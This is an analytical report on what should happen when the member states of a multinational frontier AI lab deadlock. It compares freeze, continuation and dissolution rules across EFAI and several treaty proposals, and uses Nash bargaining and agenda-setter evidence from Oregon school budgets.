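# Freeze, continue or dissolve: the default outcome when a joint AI lab's member states cannot agree

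## Joint AI labs and what counts as a deadlock

A joint AI lab is an organisation, owned and overseen by several states, that develops frontier AI models, meaning models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Private companies build today's leading models, but researchers and officials have proposed that states build them together, and on 2 December 2026 seven European states launched a lab of roughly this kind. The members of such a lab will sometimes fail to agree on whether to train or use a model, so the founders need a rule for what happens then. The disputed work could stop, it could continue, or the members could close the lab. Very little literature directly addresses the choice between these rules, so most of the evidence comes from draft AI treaties, bargaining theory, engineering data and rules that states already live under.

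### Why states might want a joint lab

One motive for a joint lab is to pool resources. In *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's press release on the new European lab, the founders argue that no European country or company can assemble the necessary computing power, capital, data and talent alone. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* also describes the project as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

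A different argument concerns control over the technology. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is a set of research notes on whether governments should jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its core proposal is a project that the United States would lead and run day to day, while other countries had real influence over a small number of decisions. According to the proposal, this should significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with a project the United States ran alone. Another note in the series raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if progress speeds up enough. A state that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to want a vote inside the project. Forethought presents the series as closer to work in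 progress than its usual publications, and the claim about catastrophe is a judgement that can't yet be tested because no joint AI lab exists.

Forethought keeps the list of shared decisions short to make the plan more feasible and avoid bureaucracy. But this means every decision on the list is important, so failing to agree on any one of them is serious.

### What the members decide

Training is the computation that produces a model. Many thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. A frontier training run, which produces a model at least as capable as the best existing one, can last for months. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's full state from which they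 can resume it. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, including inside the lab, so a lab has deployed a new model once its own programmers start working with it.

Four decisions are likely to reach the member states:

- **Starting a run.** Before the start there is no new model and nothing to switch off. If the members do nothing, nothing happens.
- **Continuing a run.** The chips are already at work, perhaps with fresh test results on the half-trained model that some members find alarming. If the members do nothing, the run carries on by itself until somebody stops it.
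- **Deploying a model.** The lab can take a model out of service later, as long as it alone holds the weights. It cannot undo what the model did in the meantime.
- **Releasing the weights.** Once outsiders have downloaded copies, no vote can bring them back.

The second decision is awkward to write rules for, because "leave things as they are" has two meanings in the middle of a training run. In legal terms it might mean that nobody does anything the members have not approved, but to the engineers it means that the machines keep running. The same problem arises when a model is already deployed and some members want it withdrawn.

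### An invented lab with five members

A hypothetical lab has five members, A to E, who hold 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10% of the votes. Decisions need a supermajority (a threshold above one half), set here at two-thirds of all votes. The lab is 60% of the way through a frontier training run on 100,000 chips. A rival outside the lab would need four months to reach the lab's present level of capability, and this time is the lab's lead.

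A and B want to continue the run. C, D and E want to halt it for more tests. That gives 60% for continuing and 40% for halting, so neither side reaches two-thirds.

C, D and E are a blocking minority, a group with enough votes to stop a proposal but not to pass its own. A and B are in much the same position despite their majority, since they can defeat a motion to halt but cannot pass a motion to continue. The camp for continuing is closer to winning, because it needs only one of C, D or E to change sides, which would bring it to 70 or 75%. Even E, with a tenth of the votes, would be enough. B has twice as many votes as E, but if B changed sides, the camp for halting would reach only 60% and would still need A.

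### Deadlock, rejection, delay and withdrawal

A deadlock occurs when no proposal, whether to go ahead or to stop, gets the votes it needs by the deadline. People also use the word more loosely for any stalled negotiation. Three other situations are easy to confuse with a deadlock.

*Rejection.* Suppose A proposes to continue the run and the proposal gets 60% of the votes. The members have rejected it, but they are not yet in deadlock. They would still reach a decision if two-thirds of the votes went to a proposal to halt, or if a compromise passed, such as continuing until the run is 80% complete and then testing. The five-member lab is in deadlock only if every such proposal has failed by the deadline.

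*Delay.* Members who haven't agreed are not in deadlock until the deadline passes. If two-thirds vote to postpone the question by two weeks, that is a decision, and a sensible one would also settle what the run does in the meantime. Under this definition, a lab whose rules contain no deadline can never be in deadlock. This is not an advantage, because the members could talk for months while the chips kept doing whatever they were doing when the talks began, unless another rule interrupted them. In practice, that would be the lab's default, even though the members never chose it.

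*Withdrawal* means that a member leaves the lab and the others stay. Because this changes who votes, it can end a deadlock without any member changing its mind. If E leaves and the lab recalculates the shares among the remaining members, A and B hold 60 of the remaining 90 points, exactly two-thirds, and the run continues. If A leaves instead, C, D and E hold 40 of the remaining 60, also exactly two-thirds, and the run halts. In both cases, the side that the departing member opposed wins. If B leaves, each side has 40 points and the deadlock remains. These results depend on recalculating the shares, and a treaty could treat a departed member's votes differently.

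### The three defaults

The default outcome is what happens under the lab's rules when there is a deadlock. It can take three basic forms:

- **Freeze:** the disputed training or deployment stops until members agree.
- **Continuation:** the disputed activity goes on until members agree to stop it.
- **Dissolution:** the members must wind up the lab if they do not agree by a deadline.

In the invented lab, a freeze means that the engineers save a checkpoint 60% of the way through the run and stop. C, D and E then get what they wanted with 40% of the votes. If the run continues, A and B get what they wanted with 60% of the votes, which is less than the rules require for a decision. If the lab dissolves, neither camp gets its way inside the lab, and somebody must decide who keeps the chips, the weights and the checkpoints. A former member with a copy of the latest checkpoint and enough chips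 of its own could resume the run alone.

A treaty can create a freeze or a continuation without using either word. The wording of the question is enough. Take the same five members, the same opinions and the same threshold of two-thirds:

| Question put to the members | In favour | Against | Result of the vote | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shall the run continue? (training needs approval) | A and B, 60% | C, D and E, 40% | Proposal fails | It stops |
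| Shall the run stop? (stopping needs approval) | C, D and E, 40% | A and B, 60% | Proposal fails | It goes on |

The votes don't determine the outcome in either row. The run stops if training needs approval, although only 40% wanted that, and continues if stopping needs approval. Whoever chose which action needs approval therefore determined the outcome, perhaps years earlier and with no particular model in mind.

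The default can also depend on how much of a run the members approved in advance. If they approved the entire run, A and B need no further vote, and C, D and E need a two-thirds majority to interrupt it. If they approved only the first 60% and required a new vote for the rest, A and B need a two-thirds majority to continue. Neither arrangement mentions deadlock, so a reader looking for a deadlock clause in the treaty could miss both.

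Labels matter for the same reason. A lab might require approval both to start a run and to stop one. Members could then dispute whether a second round of training on a finished model is a new run or part of the old one, and whether giving a half-trained model to the lab's own programmers is a deployment or a test. The answer determines which side needs the votes, so members are likely to argue about definitions when they really disagree about the model. A chair who could word the question freely would have even more power, because the chair could choose which of the table's two rows applied. Founders can reduce this problem by tying the default to an activity that engineers can measure, for example by requiring approval before any run exceeds a stated amount of computation.

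A continuation rule only makes a difference when something is already under way. If the members deadlock over starting a run or releasing weights, there is nothing to continue, so the rule has the same effect as a freeze. A founder who wanted deadlock to favour action in these cases would need a stronger rule, such as permission by silence, under which the run starts on a set date unless two-thirds object.

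### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) was launched on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée, its initiators are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission, the EU's executive. They describe it as an open, non-profit research lab that combines public computing power with private investment. It is meant to do research that is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs more computing power and engineering than academic labs have. The founders also want to keep AI specialists in Europe and help new companies grow out of the research. Telecompaper reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, so there is no training run to disagree about yet.

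The founders put the starting budget at more than €1 billion. Private partners, among them the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that most AI developers use. The yearly allocation equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop. The invented lab, with its 100,000 chips, would use it up in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. EFAI might obtain more computing power elsewhere, but with the public allocation alone it would be much smaller than the invented lab.

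The project seems to have taken longer than its backers planned. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that France, Germany and the Commission were driving a "European Frontier AI initiative" due to launch in late March. This was probably EFAI under an earlier name. If so, it launched about eight months late, which is a delay in the sense used above and is not evidence of a deadlock.

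The founders do not appear to have published any voting rules. Press coverage mentions one body, an advisory committee. Its members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The existence of an advisory committee does not establish who votes on a training run, or with what majority.

The gap probably exists because the legal body has not been set up yet. The founders intend to make EFAI a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form that member states use to run digital projects together, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approval. EFAI's rules may become public when it is approved. When the European Commission (2025) set up IMPACTS-EDIC, a consortium for public administration, it published the essential elements of the statutes that the members had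 agreed.

EFAI's statutes could resemble those of the Digital Commons EDIC in Paris, another consortium of this type. Under its statutes, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, that consortium continues indefinitely unless its Assembly of Members decides to wind it up, so it survives if the members cannot agree on closing it. If EFAI's founders copied this clause, EFAI would not dissolve automatically in a deadlock. However, they are writing for a very different kind of organisation, and the clause does not specify what would happen to a disputed training run.

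The missing rules would determine which splits count as a deadlock. If each of the seven states had one vote and decisions needed two-thirds, five states would have to agree and any three could block, so a four-to-three split either way would be a deadlock. If the Commission were an eighth voter, decisions would need six votes, and a five-to-three majority would fall short. The private partners are the larger unknown, since they have promised €800 million and nothing public shows whether that money comes with a vote.

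## What existing proposals would do if members could not agree

EFAI has not published its voting rules, but several researchers have written full or partial rules for hypothetical joint labs. Few of these proposals address deadlock directly, so in most cases readers have to infer the default from which actions need approval. The outcome in the five-member lab likewise depended on how the question was worded.

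### Training when one member has 52% of the votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed rules for a joint lab. In this note, the philosopher William MacAskill adds detail to the US-led project described earlier and drafts a treaty for it in plain English. He calls the lab "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communication satellites. MacAskill is sure that many of his specifics are wrong, but includes them to give readers something concrete to criticise.

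The lab would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on how much of the lab each member owned. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. A further 10% would go to countries "in good standing", mainly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other states and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

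Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major decisions would need two-thirds. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes the choice of company to build the AI, limits on the principles the AI is trained to follow, deployment, the release of weights and amendments to the treaty. Starting, continuing and pausing a training run are not on the list, so the United States could make any of these three decisions alone, even if every other member opposed it.

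A deadlock over an ordinary training question is almost impossible, because any proposal passes if the United States supports it and fails if the United States opposes it. A deadlock could occur only if the American government were undecided and abstained. A training run already under way would then continue, because the other members have at most 48% of the votes, too few to stop it.

The draft implies an exception, a freeze that applies only when the lab needs a new contractor, as it would at the start. The lab would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and choosing them is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. If no company got that many, the lab would have no developer and could not train anything.

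### Two versions of the deployment rule

Under MacAskill's proposal, deploying a model or releasing its weights needs a two-thirds majority, so neither happens if the vote falls short. This amounts to a freeze, though MacAskill doesn't spell that out.

Taking a model out of service is harder to classify, because the list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not when to withdraw one. If withdrawal is an ordinary decision, the United States could withdraw a model alone, and it could also keep one in use against the wishes of every other member.

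The note also gives two versions of the two-thirds rule. In MacAskill's summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Forethought does not explain the difference, which may be an oversight.

The difference changes who can block a deployment. Suppose the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of just under 2% each, and four of them, with 7.5% of the equity between them, oppose deploying a model while everyone else is in favour. The lab could still deploy the model under the draft treaty, but the summary's rule would block it because only five of the nine founders have agreed.

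There is a second ambiguity, about how to count equity that carries no vote. The summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, but companies can buy equity without getting votes, and it is unclear whether the countries that receive the 10% can vote with it. In the extreme case, companies buy the whole 23%, those countries have no vote, and only the founders' 67 points remain. There are then two ways to calculate a two-thirds majority:

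- **Two-thirds of the 67 voting points.** The United States has 78% of these and can deploy a model alone.
- **Two-thirds of all 100 points.** A proposal needs 66.7 of the 67 available, so any founder with more than a third of a point can block it.

MacAskill probably intends neither result, since he describes the higher threshold as a meaningful constraint on American power. Requiring six founders would rule out the first result, because the United States would always need five other founders. The omission of this requirement from the draft treaty is therefore important.

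### Locks and off-switches

MacAskill's proposal would also have the lab encrypt the model's weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Cryptographers can split a key in this way with Shamir's secret sharing. For nine founders and a threshold of six, the lab would pick a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the decryption key, then give each founder one other point on the curve. Six points determine a polynomial of degree five, so any six founders can calculate the key. With five points, there is a matching curve for every possible key, so five founders who pool their parts still learn nothing about the key.

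This lock would restore much of what the draft treaty leaves out. Even if the United States had enough votes on its own to deploy a model, it would need five other founders to decrypt it. But the draft doesn't mention the lock either, so states that signed the treaty as written would have no right to one.

The lock is also less useful during training, when the chips must work with the weights in usable form. If it covered checkpoints as well as finished models, engineers would need six founders to resume a run after any interruption, even a power cut. The United States could keep a run going with its votes alone, but if the run stopped, the default would become a freeze. This is an inference, since MacAskill doesn't discuss checkpoints.

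The second device is an off-switch in every data centre that every founding member's leaders could reach. It is meant to prevent the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. The wording suggests that each government could use the switch without the others' consent, so New Zealand could halt a training run that the other eight founders supported. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept this, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own.

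The votes and the switches therefore imply different defaults for training. Under the voting rules, a run continues for as long as the United States wants, but any founder willing to bear the political consequences can stop it with a switch. The proposal does not settle whether a founder may use the switch in an ordinary dispute about a training run, or who may turn the machines back on.

### If no scaling policy gets a supermajority

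The draft treaty requires AI development to follow a "responsible scaling policy" approved by a supermajority of the votes. AI companies use this term for a document that sets out which tests and safeguards a developer needs as its models become more capable. Since the United States can decide on individual training runs by itself, the vote on this policy would be the other members' main formal influence over training. The draft has no rule for what happens if no policy passes.

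One reading is that the lab can't train anything until it has a policy. Deadlock would then freeze training, and any group with more than a third of the votes could prolong the freeze. The other reading is that training remains an ordinary decision and the lack of a policy removes a constraint. The United States could then start a training run with its own vote alone, with no agreed safeguards. The first reading fits the wording better, because a lab that trains without a policy is not following one. But the point is too important to leave to interpretation, and one sentence forbidding training before the members adopt a policy would settle it.

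A deadlock over replacing an existing policy would probably be less disruptive, because the old policy would presumably stay in force, even if its tests had become too weak for the newest models.

MacAskill intends the treaty as an interim arrangement, which the members must replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. He does not specify what happens if they miss the deadline. If the treaty expired, the lab would lose its legal basis, which would resemble dissolution. If it stayed in force until the members agreed on a replacement, the lab would continue under rules that favour the United States.

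### The 60-day rule in the original Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired the proposal, did have a rule for when its members could not agree. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some European members had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days.

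Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so after 60 days the United States could proceed with their votes and no European support. The Europeans could delay a launch but couldn't block it forever, and the United States could never act alone. This rule doesn't fully match any of the three basic defaults, because it makes a decision easier to reach instead of determining what happens without one. Members could still deadlock if the United States couldn't get 8.5% from other members.

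Most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous in the end, so its history is weak evidence of how well the rule would work in a bitter dispute. Intelsat for AGI copies the weighted votes and the supermajority, but not the 60-day step. There may be a good reason to leave that step out, because it would make deployment easier when members still had objections.

### A treaty whose default is a ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much more explicit answer. It is a draft treaty to halt frontier development, so it would not create a joint lab, but its decision rules are relevant to one.

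The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can add others.

Article III contains a deadlock rule. Every "proactive" decision of the Council needs consensus, and if the members can't reach it, the proposed changes "are not adopted". The existing rules, including the ban on large training runs, then stay in force. Amendments also need consensus. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for eventually lifting the restrictions might include a globally monitored AI project. The United States or China could therefore keep such a project from training large models by refusing to change the treaty.

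However, keeping the existing rules doesn't always favour caution. A separate technical body manages the agreement's details, and each Council member can veto its decisions. The body's head can change some limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose researchers discover a much more efficient way to train models, and the head of the technical body lowers the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. China approves the change, but the United States does not. After 30 days the threshold goes back to 10²⁴, so the failure to agree results in looser control.

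A fixed limit also becomes less strict over time if training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of deadlock in the Council at that rate, a training run at the unchanged limit could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation when the deadlock began. The draft restricts AI research partly to prevent this. If those restrictions failed, capabilities could keep growing under unchanged rules.

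The rules for individual runs also treat disagreement differently before and after a run starts. A run between the two thresholds can't start until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing, so the default if they disagree is a freeze. Once the run is under way, the technical body can order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities. But Council members can veto the technical body's decisions, and Article III makes no exception for pause orders. Read literally, these rules would let either state cancel a pause, and the run would continue. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this, and they could fix it by exempting pause orders from the veto.

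The treaty would restrict deployment less. MIRI's *Summary* explains that Article I prohibits states from deploying superintelligence, but the agreement is meant to preserve the use of current, safe AI. A deadlock would leave both the prohibition and the use of current AI in place.

Dissolution is not the default in this draft either. The agreement has no end date, and a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it must also hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. This requirement is meant to prevent a state from escaping the ban by withdrawing. A joint lab might need a similar rule for departing members.

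### Plans that leave the decision rule open

An older proposal put the burden of proof on those who wanted to build. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the world's only AGI project. Innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and beneficial. In the more detailed plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), the lab would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones. If it could not prove they were safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

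This is close to a freeze, but Hausenloy and colleagues gave no voting rule and did not say who would judge the proof. Members could easily disagree about whether a proof was good enough. Presumably a disputed proof wouldn't count, so development would stop. Since the plan also banned advanced training outside MAGIC, a deadlock inside the lab would stop all lawful frontier development in the participating states.

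In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. States could make decisions by consensus, with one vote each, or with votes weighted partly by funding, but he thinks all three methods risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the American government would make the main decisions and consult the others, who could object or leave.

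A formal deadlock can't occur if only one member decides. The allies would still have some leverage, mainly between training runs, because Belfield expects the partnership to decide every one or two years whether to build a new computing cluster and train a new model on it. If the allies refused to pay for the next cluster, the United States could probably finish the current run, particularly since Belfield would put the clusters in the United States. But it might struggle to fund the next cluster alone or to obtain chips from allied suppliers.

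One of Belfield's options for deployment is to transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in the participating countries. If the members later disagreed about the model, those copies would stay in use unless the licences allowed someone to withdraw them. This is again an inference, because Belfield doesn't set out a procedure for recalling a model.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are the most openly worried about slow decisions, and want to avoid the lengthy consensus processes that have held back some earlier international projects. They propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone, which makes their plan the closest of these proposals to EFAI. Member states would oversee the partnership, while its appointed leaders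 would have "operational autonomy".

The Blueprint has no voting rule or deadlock clause. Leaders with operational autonomy could presumably continue an approved training run while the governments argued, which suggests that the default would be to continue. But this inference is weak, because Abecassis and colleagues do not list the decisions that the leaders could make. Their wish for speed doesn't indicate a default either, because neither an automatic stop nor an automatic permission to continue would need a meeting.

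Deployment is even less certain. Under the Blueprint, the founding members would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these options, but there is no fallback if they can't agree. A model that nobody had authorised for use would probably stay inside the lab.

### The defaults compared

The proposals imply quite different outcomes, most of which are inferences. A default counts as "stated" below only if the proposal itself gives the rule.

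| Proposal | Voting rule | Default for training | Default for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, summary (Forethought) | Simple majority for most decisions; two-thirds of votes and of founders for major ones | The United States decides; if it abstains, an existing run continues (inferred) | Freeze (inferred) |
| Intelsat for AGI, draft treaty (Forethought) | The same, but without the founders' two-thirds | The same (inferred); unclear if no scaling policy passes | Freeze (inferred), though the United States might be able to approve deployment alone |
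| Halt treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Consensus of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China | The ban on large runs stays (stated); smaller runs can't start without both states' approval (stated), but may continue if one state vetoes a pause (inferred) | Current AI stays in use and the ban on superintelligence remains (inferred) |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | None given | Freeze if safety is unproven (stated) or disputed (inferred) | Freeze (inferred) |
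| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The United States decides after consulting others | The United States decides; allies can withhold support for the next run (inferred) | The United States decides; licensed copies stay in use (inferred) |
| Blueprint (Abecassis and colleagues) | None given | Continuation (weakly inferred) | Probably a freeze until the founders choose a release model (weakly inferred) |

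## How the default outcome changes what members will accept

Intelsat's members settled most questions unanimously, and a joint lab's members may also settle most disputes before a deadline passes. A lab could therefore go for years without applying its default, but the default would still influence what members agreed to. Each member compares any offer it receives with its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get if negotiations failed and the default applied.

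Suppose the offer is to pause a training run for two months, and one member wants no pause. Accepting delays the run by two months if it would otherwise continue, but shortens the delay by ten months if it would otherwise stop for a year. The offer and the member's opinion of the model are the same in both cases.

### Two blocs and a delay

The effect can be calculated for a simplified version of the five-member lab. A and B form a bloc called Go, C, D and E form a bloc called Wait, and for now each bloc acts as one. The blocs are negotiating how many months, d, to pause the run before finishing it.

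Go wants no delay and loses one point for every month, so its payoff from a delay of d months is −d. Wait wants six months for more tests and loses one point for every month above or below that, so its payoff is −|d − 6|. Neither bloc wants more than six months, so any sensible agreement would set a delay of between zero and six months.

The blocs' disagreement payoffs depend on the default. Continuation means no delay, which is worth 0 to Go and −6 to Wait. A freeze has no fixed end, but if it lasted 12 months in practice, Go would get −12, and Wait would get −6 because a year is six months longer than it wants. Dissolution is worth −10 to each bloc. These numbers are invented, and different ones would change the results.

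The mathematician John Nash worked out what two rational bargainers would agree to in such a situation. According to Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, they choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement payoffs:

(Go's payoff − Go's disagreement payoff) × (Wait's payoff − Wait's disagreement payoff)

Nash showed that only this product formula meets four conditions. The bargainers don't settle for one agreement when another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. The agreement stays the same if options they wouldn't have chosen are removed. It also stays the same if either bargainer measures its own payoff in a different unit.

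Under dissolution, an agreement on d months gives Go a gain of 10 − d and Wait a gain of 4 + d. The product (10 − d)(4 + d) is largest at three months, where it equals 7 × 7 = 49, compared with 48 at two or four months. The blocs therefore agree on three months, which gives each a gain of 7.

Under a freeze, Go gains 12 − d and Wait gains d, so the product is (12 − d) × d. It is largest at six months, the delay Wait wanted. Under continuation, any delay would leave Go worse off than no agreement. Nash considered only cases in which both sides could gain, but it is clear enough here that the run goes on with no delay.

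A general formula covers all three cases. If failure would cost Go g points and Wait w points, the agreed delay is

d = 3 + (g − w)/2

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of six. Only the difference between the two costs matters. If dissolution cost each bloc 100 points instead of 10, they would still agree on three months, so a harsh default meant to force agreement doesn't by itself favour either side.

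An unequal default changes the delay the blocs agree on. Suppose that Go's members have enough chips and engineers to manage alone, so they lose only 2 points from dissolution while Wait still loses 10. The formula gives 3 + (2 − 10)/2 = −1, and since a delay can't be negative, the blocs agree on none. The treaty's default is still dissolution, but Wait has lost the three months it would otherwise have obtained. Go would get everything it wanted if it lost 4 points or fewer from dissolution. The division of chips and weights after dissolution is therefore as important to the bargaining as the dissolution clause.

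### When one bloc makes the only offer

Nash assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled and gave neither control over the proposals. In many organisations, though, one party drafts the text and the others can only accept or reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this situation using local budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants to spend as much as possible and puts one figure to the voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that is set by law and that the official can't control.

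The official's problem is to

maximise E, subject to b₁(E) + b₂(E) + … + bₙ(E) ≥ n/2

where E is the proposed spending and n is the number of voters. The term bᵢ(E) equals 1 if voter i likes the proposal at least as much as the fallback, and 0 otherwise. In words, the official proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters prefer to the fallback.

Suppose voters dislike overspending and underspending equally, and the voter whose support decides the result would ideally spend m, which is more than the fallback q. The official then proposes 2m − q, which is as far above the voter's ideal as the fallback is below it. With an ideal of $1,000 per pupil and a fallback of $800, the official can get $1,200. If the law lowers the fallback to $400, the amount the official can get rises to $1,600.

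Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, although the old bridge's condition does not affect how large the new one should be. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a plan they all consider too expensive.

The same reasoning applies to the delay, with Go as the official and Wait as the voter. Go wants as little delay as possible. Wait's ideal is six months and the freeze would last 12, so Go can offer no delay at all (2 × 6 − 12 = 0). Wait gains nothing by refusing, because zero and 12 months are equally far from its ideal. Go might add a few days to make sure Wait accepts. If Wait makes the only offer instead, it asks for six months, and Go accepts because six is better than 12.

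| Default | Disagreement payoffs (Go, Wait) | Nash solution | Go makes the only offer | Wait makes the only offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0, −6 | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| Dissolution | −10, −10 | 3 months | 0 months | 6 months |
| Freeze | −12, −6 | 6 months | 0 months | 6 months |
| Dissolution, Go can manage alone | −2, −10 | 0 months | 0 months | 2 months |

The right to make the only offer is worth the whole six months under a freeze or an equally damaging dissolution, but nothing under continuation, because Go would reject any delay.

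Wait is better off with a shorter freeze. If the freeze lasted nine months instead of 12, Wait would lose only 3 points by refusing, so Go would have to offer at least three months. A founder who lengthened the freeze to help cautious members could therefore weaken them.

This result depends on how much the cautious members would mind a long freeze, because the bargaining power a freeze gives them comes from their willingness to live with it. Suppose Wait wanted at least six months and didn't mind any delay beyond that. It would then lose nothing from a year's freeze, so it could refuse any offer of less than six months.

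### Evidence from Oregon's school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model on school districts in Oregon, where officials wrote the budgets and residents voted on them. A district could spend up to a fallback amount without asking the voters. This was roughly a base related to the district's spending in 1916, growing 6% a year since then. It varied widely between districts and was zero in many.

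Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. The average first proposal was $957 per pupil. After accounting for household income, the cost to local taxpayers and the number of pupils per family, they estimated that a fallback below about $211 per pupil was too low to keep the schools open. Officials in districts just below this threshold proposed spending 14.3% more than officials in districts just above it.

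Schools in some districts did close for several months after voters rejected a budget. But voters still seem to have overestimated the danger, because they behaved as if the state's grants to their schools didn't exist. These grants averaged $229 per pupil, enough on their own to lift nearly every district above the threshold. Members' beliefs about the default may therefore matter more than its real effects.

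The evidence is weaker for districts where a rejected budget wouldn't have closed the schools. Above the threshold, Ladha and colleagues found that a 10% higher fallback went with a proposal about 2% higher, whereas the simplest version of the model predicts a lower proposal. They estimated that a district with a fallback of twice the threshold would propose about as much as one that faced closure. They had expected that uncertainty about who would vote could have this effect. Another possible explanation is that districts that spent generously in 1916 still had residents who cared more about schools.

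Oregon later changed the fallback rule itself, which allowed a more convincing test than a comparison between districts. In 1987, voters approved a "safety net" for districts whose budgets failed. From then until 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending, without adjustment for inflation. In 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had to ask voters for money every year, according to Education Week (1989). Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used the change to test the theory again and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

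The effect also seems to depend on the organisation's size. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) examined Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to get more money than the median voter wanted. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) studied 544 districts in New York State and found that large districts also behaved more like the model's official, while small districts made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted.

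Unlike Oregon's voters, a joint lab's handful of members would have professional negotiators and could normally make their own proposals. The proposer's advantage should therefore be smaller than in Oregon, unless the lab's rules let only one member, or only the lab's management, draft proposals. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) suggests that such a rule would matter. It concluded that, in some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. It did not establish how wide that range is, and it concerns the agenda rather than the default.

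### Hidden information, divided blocs and side payments

Voters in Oregon rejected the first proposed budget in 42 of the 111 districts, so officials cannot have known exactly what voters would accept. Of those districts, 25 passed a budget at the second attempt, 13 at the third and four at the fourth.

Officials made few concessions after the first defeat. Of the 42 districts, 16 proposed the same budget again, three proposed slightly more and only ten cut it by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out for later votes and that some opponents changed their minds as closure approached. An unchanged offer can thus gain support as the deadline for the default nears.

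In a joint lab, hidden information could cause a breakdown that nobody wanted. Suppose the default is dissolution, Wait makes the only offer, and Wait thinks there is a 30% chance that Go could manage alone. If Wait asks for six months, a Go bloc that needs the lab accepts, but one that can manage alone refuses, because it loses only 2 points from dissolution. Wait's average payoff is then 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−10) = −3. If Wait asks for two months, Go accepts in either case and Wait gets −4. Wait therefore does better on average by asking for six months, despite the 30% chance of dissolution.

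But the lab dissolves three times in ten, even though both blocs would have preferred a one-month delay. Go can't easily prevent this by telling Wait that it could manage alone, because Go would benefit from saying so even if it weren't true.

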